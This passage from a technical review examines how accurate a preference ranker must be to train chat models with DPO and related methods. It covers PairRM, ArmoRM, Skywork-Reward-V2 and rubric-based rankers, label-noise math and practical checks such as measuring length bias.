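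Bai and colleagues suggest that COPO gained more than SELM because a policy that tries a wider range of answers needs a more accurate ranker. This is plausible, since a ranker is most likely to be wrong about unusual answers. But the difference between the two gains is only 1.7 points and depends on four separately measured scores, so it could easily be noise. The policy also generated its answers at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next word, which is odd for a method meant to encourage exploration.

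In another experiment, they replaced PairRM with a *discriminator*, a reward model they trained themselves using the Bradley-Terry model. After three rounds of DPO, the LC win rate was 22.03% with the discriminator and 22.19% with PairRM, and the differences in the earlier rounds were equally small. In this test, training a new ranker brought no benefit over using the existing PairRM.

This experiment seems more likely to have used Zephyr, an older 7-billion-parameter chat model, as the policy than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the accompanying text names. The PairRM scores are identical to those listed for Zephyr elsewhere in the paper, and if the discriminator runs had used Llama 3, they would have ended below its untrained score of 22.9%.

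### Gemma 2 and human votes

ArmoRM's labels appear to have their largest advantage on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Meng and colleagues raised its LC win rate from 51.1% to 67.8% with DPO and to 72.4% with SimPO. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 40.8 to 58.9 with DPO and to 59.1 with SimPO, a much larger increase than any of the Llama 3 policies achieved.

For the Gemma 2 version of SPPO, the Hugging Face model card *Gemma 2 9B It SPPO Iter2* lists length-controlled win rates of 48.7%, 50.9% and 53.3% over three rounds. The card credits Snorkel's PairRM dataset for the three-way split of the prompts, and the ranker was probably PairRM too, as in Wu and colleagues' other runs. Compared with the starting score that Meng and colleagues report, the final policy gained 9.6 points in raw win rate but only 2.2 in length-controlled win rate, while its answers grew 15% longer.

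That leaves the SPPO policy 14.5 points behind DPO with ArmoRM's labels. PairRM may have had trouble distinguishing Gemma 2's good answers from its slightly better ones, which would have limited how much it could improve an already strong policy. The gap is weak evidence for this, though, because the two projects used different losses and settings. An evaluation difference like the three-point gap between Llama 3's two starting scores could also hide or exaggerate SPPO's small gain.

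Gemma 2 also provides the best evidence from human users. Meng and colleagues used only automatic benchmarks while developing their models, then submitted the SimPO version of Gemma 2 to Chatbot Arena. By 16 September 2024, users' votes had placed it 25th, ahead of the original model at 36th, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A bias in GPT-4's judgments can't explain this result because the rankings came from human votes.

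The votes support the recipe as a whole but don't establish how much ArmoRM contributed, since nobody submitted a matching policy trained on PairRM's labels. Length may also have helped. The SimPO policy's answers on AlpacaEval were 17% longer than the original model's, and Arena's analysis had found that length affects its rankings.

The trained model's LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 72.4%, far above the 55.0% of the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but Arena's voters ranked the trained model only 25th. People preferred it to the original model, but its AlpacaEval score greatly overstated its standing among the strongest models.

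## How weak can a ranker be and still be useful?

A ranker that is right only 65% of the time can still improve a policy, as long as its mistakes aren't all in the same direction. PairRM was probably right 65% to 78% of the time on pairs of similar answers, and the best policy trained on its labels gained almost 19 points in LC win rate.

### Random errors shrink the update

At the start of a DPO round, the policy equals its reference, so every pair has the same gradient weight, one half. Take a pair in which $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one. A correct label moves the policy in the direction

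$$g=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x),$$

and a wrong label moves it equally far in the opposite direction. If each label is correct with probability $p$, whatever the answers contain, the expected step is proportional to

$$p\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g-(1-p)\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g=(2p-1)\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g.$$

With a ranker that is 65% accurate, the expected step is 0.3 times as large as with a perfect ranker, and at 78% accuracy it is 0.56 times as large. At 50% the expected step is zero, and below 50% it moves the policy in the wrong direction.

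The average step still points the right way, but it is smaller, and each pair is as noisy as before. With labeling accuracy $p$, it takes $1/(2p-1)^2$ times as many pairs to get as clear a signal as perfect labels would give, which is about 11 times as many at 65% accuracy and three times as many at 78%. By this rough measure, 60,000 pairs labeled with 65% accuracy are worth about 5,400 perfectly labeled ones.

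Random errors also limit how far DPO moves the policy. Let $z$ be the argument of $\sigma$ in the DPO loss when the better answer is the chosen one, and let $p$ be the ranker's accuracy. Averaged over many similar pairs, the gradient is proportional to $p-\sigma(z)$. With perfect labels the gradient never reaches zero, but at 65% accuracy it reaches zero at $z=0.62$, where the policy's implied preference for the better answer is also 65%.

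### Systematic errors change its direction

Suppose that in every pair one answer is better and one is more polished, and that in 70% of pairs these are the same answer. One ranker gets 30% of labels wrong at random. Another always picks the polished answer, so it is also wrong 30% of the time. Counting each pair as a push of +1 or −1 gives these averages:

| Labels | Push toward quality | Push toward polish |
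|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 30% wrong at random | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Polished answer always chosen | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Both rankers are equally accurate and push the model equally hard toward quality, but the biased one pushes it six times as hard toward polish. With more pairs, the random errors would average out, but the model would learn the bias more reliably.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) show how badly this can go. They deliberately flipped 30% or 45% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and ran DPO directly on the corrupted pairs. Separately, they trained a ranker on those pairs and used it for three rounds of iterative DPO. The policy and the ranker both started from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates against that model, according to a separate reward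 model.

| Labels flipped | DPO on the dataset | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Iterative DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 53.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 53.4% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

Iterative DPO still worked with 30% of labels flipped. With 45% flipped, the expected step has a tenth of its full strength. The direct DPO run then ended slightly above 50%, about as one would expect, but the iterative run collapsed.

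Zhang, Zhou and Cai attribute the collapse to the ranker's loss of accuracy. Low accuracy alone doesn't seem enough to explain it, because purely random labels should leave the policy near where it started. More likely, the ranker turned random errors into systematic ones. A network fitted to mostly meaningless labels still learns some pattern and applies it to every new answer. The policy also trained on the best and worst of eight answers, which would have amplified that pattern.

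### What choosing the best and worst of five does

Pairing the ranker's top and bottom picks lowers the error rate. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed and the ranker's score is quality plus independent, normally distributed error. A ranker that orders 65% of random pairs correctly then orders its top and bottom picks out of five correctly about 79% of the time. A ranker that is right on 78% of random pairs reaches about 95%. The expected first step rises from 0.3 to 0.58 of full strength for the weaker ranker and from 0.56 to about 0.9 for the stronger one.

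A weak ranker can still be useful for picking the best and worst of five responses. Their scores are, on average, twice as far apart as those of two random responses, so it takes a larger error to put them in the wrong order.

But if the ranker's "error" is really a preference for polish, the same selection also doubles the difference in polish. For the 65% ranker, the chosen and rejected answers would differ by about one standard deviation in quality and about two in polish. The share of wrong labels in the training pairs can therefore fall, here from 35% to 21%, while the ranker's bias does more harm to the policy. Sampling more answers per prompt would further widen the gaps in both quality and polish.

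### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it reranks answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor to RewardBench in which a reward model must usually find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. They also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from the same policy on tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and chat. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

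In training, by contrast, extra accuracy beyond a decent level helped very little. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy with PPO. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 over nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similar ones, which roughly matched the 60.3 average of a model trained with DPO on the same preference data.

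Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They had started from a different model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The same pattern does not seem to hold for DPO. PairRM was useful even though its encoder is unrelated to Mistral or Llama, and ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3, gave large gains on Gemma 2. DPO may be less sensitive to these mismatches because it needs only the order of a few sampled answers, while PPO keeps searching for high-scoring answers and is more likely to find ones that the reward model misjudges.

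Two papers go further and report cases where less accurate reward models did better. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 models with PPO to write long answers to factual questions. They used reward models from different points in training, with accuracies ranging from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies.

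I would not put much weight on this one, a reader might say, and the design supports the doubt.

The reward models that graded the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the most accurate ones used in training. Accuracy also rose with training time, so overfitting could explain what looks like harm from too much accuracy. Chen and colleagues caution that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture.

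Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a better explanation of how accuracy and usefulness can come apart. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO also respond to how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this by the *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers from the policy:

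$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward model's scores to the power $-1/3$. A reward model can therefore order every answer correctly and still make training very slow if it gives all the likely answers almost the same score.

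To test this, they treated ArmoRM's score as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with several imperfect reward models. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together did worse than the imperfect ones. None of the imperfect models ranked more than 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly, yet for the first couple of epochs, training with an imperfect model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the imperfect models lost their advantage and the true reward could fall.

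The variance result doesn't apply to Snorkel's recipe, because compressing the scores leaves their order unchanged and DPO would get the same pairs. The result is more relevant to SPPO, whose first step for each answer is proportional to $\hat P(y)-\tfrac12$, so a ranker that put every win rate near 50% would barely change the policy.

Another of their measurements does matter for DPO. The reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy itself:

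| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The last reward model is clearly the most accurate on UltraFeedback's existing answers but the least accurate on the answers it would have to label. By the $2p-1$ rule, its labels would give DPO about half the initial push that the first model's labels would. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimization. A public benchmark can thus rank two rankers in the wrong order for a particular policy. *RewardBench* may have done so, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the scores of RewardBench's top models and the results of training with them.

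### A 0.6-billion-parameter reward model from 2025

A small ranker can be much more accurate than PairRM. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest of its eight reward models, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 85.2% on RewardBench. PairRM averaged about 58%, mainly because of low scores on safety and reasoning.

The small model also beats ArmoRM, which is thirteen times its size, on five of the seven benchmarks in the paper. On RM-Bench, the test of style bias, it scores 74.4% against ArmoRM's 69.2%. ArmoRM scores higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

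Better data seems to be the main reason, since the training loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set of pairs, using search engines for facts and running code where needed. The team trained a reward model on the early data and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. Language models then labeled these pairs, using the human-checked examples as context. After eight such cycles, automatic filters extended the process to the rest of the pool.

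The 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 61.3% on RewardBench 2, within the range of reward-model scores that led to about equally good PPO policies in Malik and colleagues' experiments. That is encouraging for small rankers, but those PPO runs used reward models related to the policy, and a benchmark score doesn't measure how well this model would rank a given policy's answers.

### How projects label pairs in 2026

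Newer rankers often write out their reasons before choosing. Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, consists of two 8-billion-parameter models. One reads the prompt and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The other compares two answers against each criterion and picks a winner. To make a DPO pair, the policy writes two answers and the ranker compares them in both orders. The pair is kept only if the same answer wins both times. This filter removes errors caused by answer order, but not biases that favor the same answer in either position.

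A rubric could help with PairRM's worst weakness, its preference for polished answers to the wrong question. In one example from RewardBench's Chat Hard category, the question is whether a thumb war is violent, and the worse answer discusses armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion requires the answer to address thumb wars directly, which rules out the worse answer. But across the whole category, Rubric-ARM scores 79.6%, only about three points above ArmoRM, which generates no text.

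A ranker that gives written reasons can pick a winner based on superficial features and then invent criteria to justify the choice. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that training a ranker only on whether it picked the right winner raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The paper's method, STEP-GRM, adds a second model during training that sees one criterion at a time and is never shown the overall winner. Rewarding the ranker for agreeing with this model, along with guidance from reference rubrics, raised the two figures to 76.7% and 65.8%.

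Both papers used their rankers to label DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both took their comparison results from earlier work.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3 | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Prompted language model | 51.0 | 28.8% | 33.4% |
| ArmoRM | 50.8 | 37.6% | 38.1% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 44.8% | 41.5% |
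| STEP-GRM, 8B | 56.6 | 47.7% | 42.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 57.8 | 47.1% | 42.5% |
| Rubric-ARM, iterative DPO | 58.8 | 52.0% | 44.0% |

Labels from a prompted language model made the policy slightly worse, so written judgments aren't necessarily useful. STEP-GRM and Rubric-ARM gave the best results, but with a single run of DPO their LC win rates are at most a point higher than the Skywork reward model's, which only outputs a score. ArmoRM's small effect is more surprising, given its large gains on Llama 3 and Gemma 2. A ranker's usefulness evidently depends on the policy and the training recipe as well as on the ranker itself.

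Writing out reasons also takes time. Rubric-ARM took 33.5 seconds on 100 RewardBench 2 prompts, while RM-R1, a ranker of similar size that reasons at length, took 171 to 260 seconds.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai avoid repeated labeling altogether by running the ranker once over an existing dataset. Their method, DP3O, keeps the ranker's probability instead of turning it into a yes-or-no label. If $\hat p$ is the ranker's probability that the chosen answer is better, the loss for one pair is

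$$-\,q\log\sigma(z)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-z),\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $z$ is again the argument of $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, now for the chosen answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much the original label counts. With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha=0$, the pair's initial gradient weight is $\hat p-\tfrac12$, so a pair on which the ranker is only 55% sure gets a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5. A weak ranker does less harm this way, provided that it is unsure about the pairs it gets wrong.

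In Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiment without flipped labels, DP3O took 1.55 hours, 42% less than the 2.67 hours for three rounds of iterative DPO. They call the results comparable, which slightly overstates how well DP3O did. Averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred answers, the win rate was 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO, so DP3O closed about half the gap between the other two. With 45% of labels flipped, DP3O still beat the starting model 54.2% of the time, while iterative DPO collapsed.

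### Checks for anyone using a small ranker

The most useful check is to have a much stronger model compare a few hundred of the policy's own pairs, in both orders, and measure how often the ranker agrees. With 400 pairs, a measured agreement of 65% has a margin of error of about five points, which puts the strength of the first DPO step between 0.2 and 0.4. The check should include random pairs as well as the best-and-worst pairs used for training, since the selection can hide a poor ranker. Someone should also read the disagreements. If they have nothing in common, more data will help, but if the ranker keeps choosing the answer with more headings, more data will make the problem worse. The stronger model should preferably come from a different family than the benchmark's judge, or the check will favor the same kinds of answers as the final test.

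Length bias is the easiest bias to measure, by comparing how often the ranker and the stronger model choose the longer answer on the same pairs. A ranker that picks the longer answer 62% of the time isn't necessarily biased, because longer answers may be better, but it probably is biased if the stronger model picks the longer answer only 54% of the time. The count should be repeated every round because the policy's answers change.

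A length bias can be corrected without retraining the ranker. One simple method is to estimate how much the score rises with length among answers to the same prompt, and subtract that amount:

$$\tilde s(y)=s(y)-b\,|y|.$$

Suppose the length penalty $b$ is 0.02 per 100 characters. A 2,400-character answer that scored 0.47 drops to −0.01, and an 1,800-character answer that scored 0.40 drops to 0.04, so the shorter answer becomes the chosen one. Subtracting the whole length trend would also remove credit for useful detail. A safer choice is the value of $b$ at which the ranker picks the longer answer as often as the stronger model does. If they already pick it equally often, it is better to leave out the correction, because an unneeded one can lower the LC win rate, as it did with PairRM's labels on Mistral.

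Finally, each round should end with a test that uses neither the ranker nor a judge, such as GSM8K for mathematics or automatically checked programming problems. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, a drop of four points or more between rounds is unlikely to be due to chance. In Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO run, the GSM8K results were a much clearer reason than the LC win rate to go back to the second-round policy.
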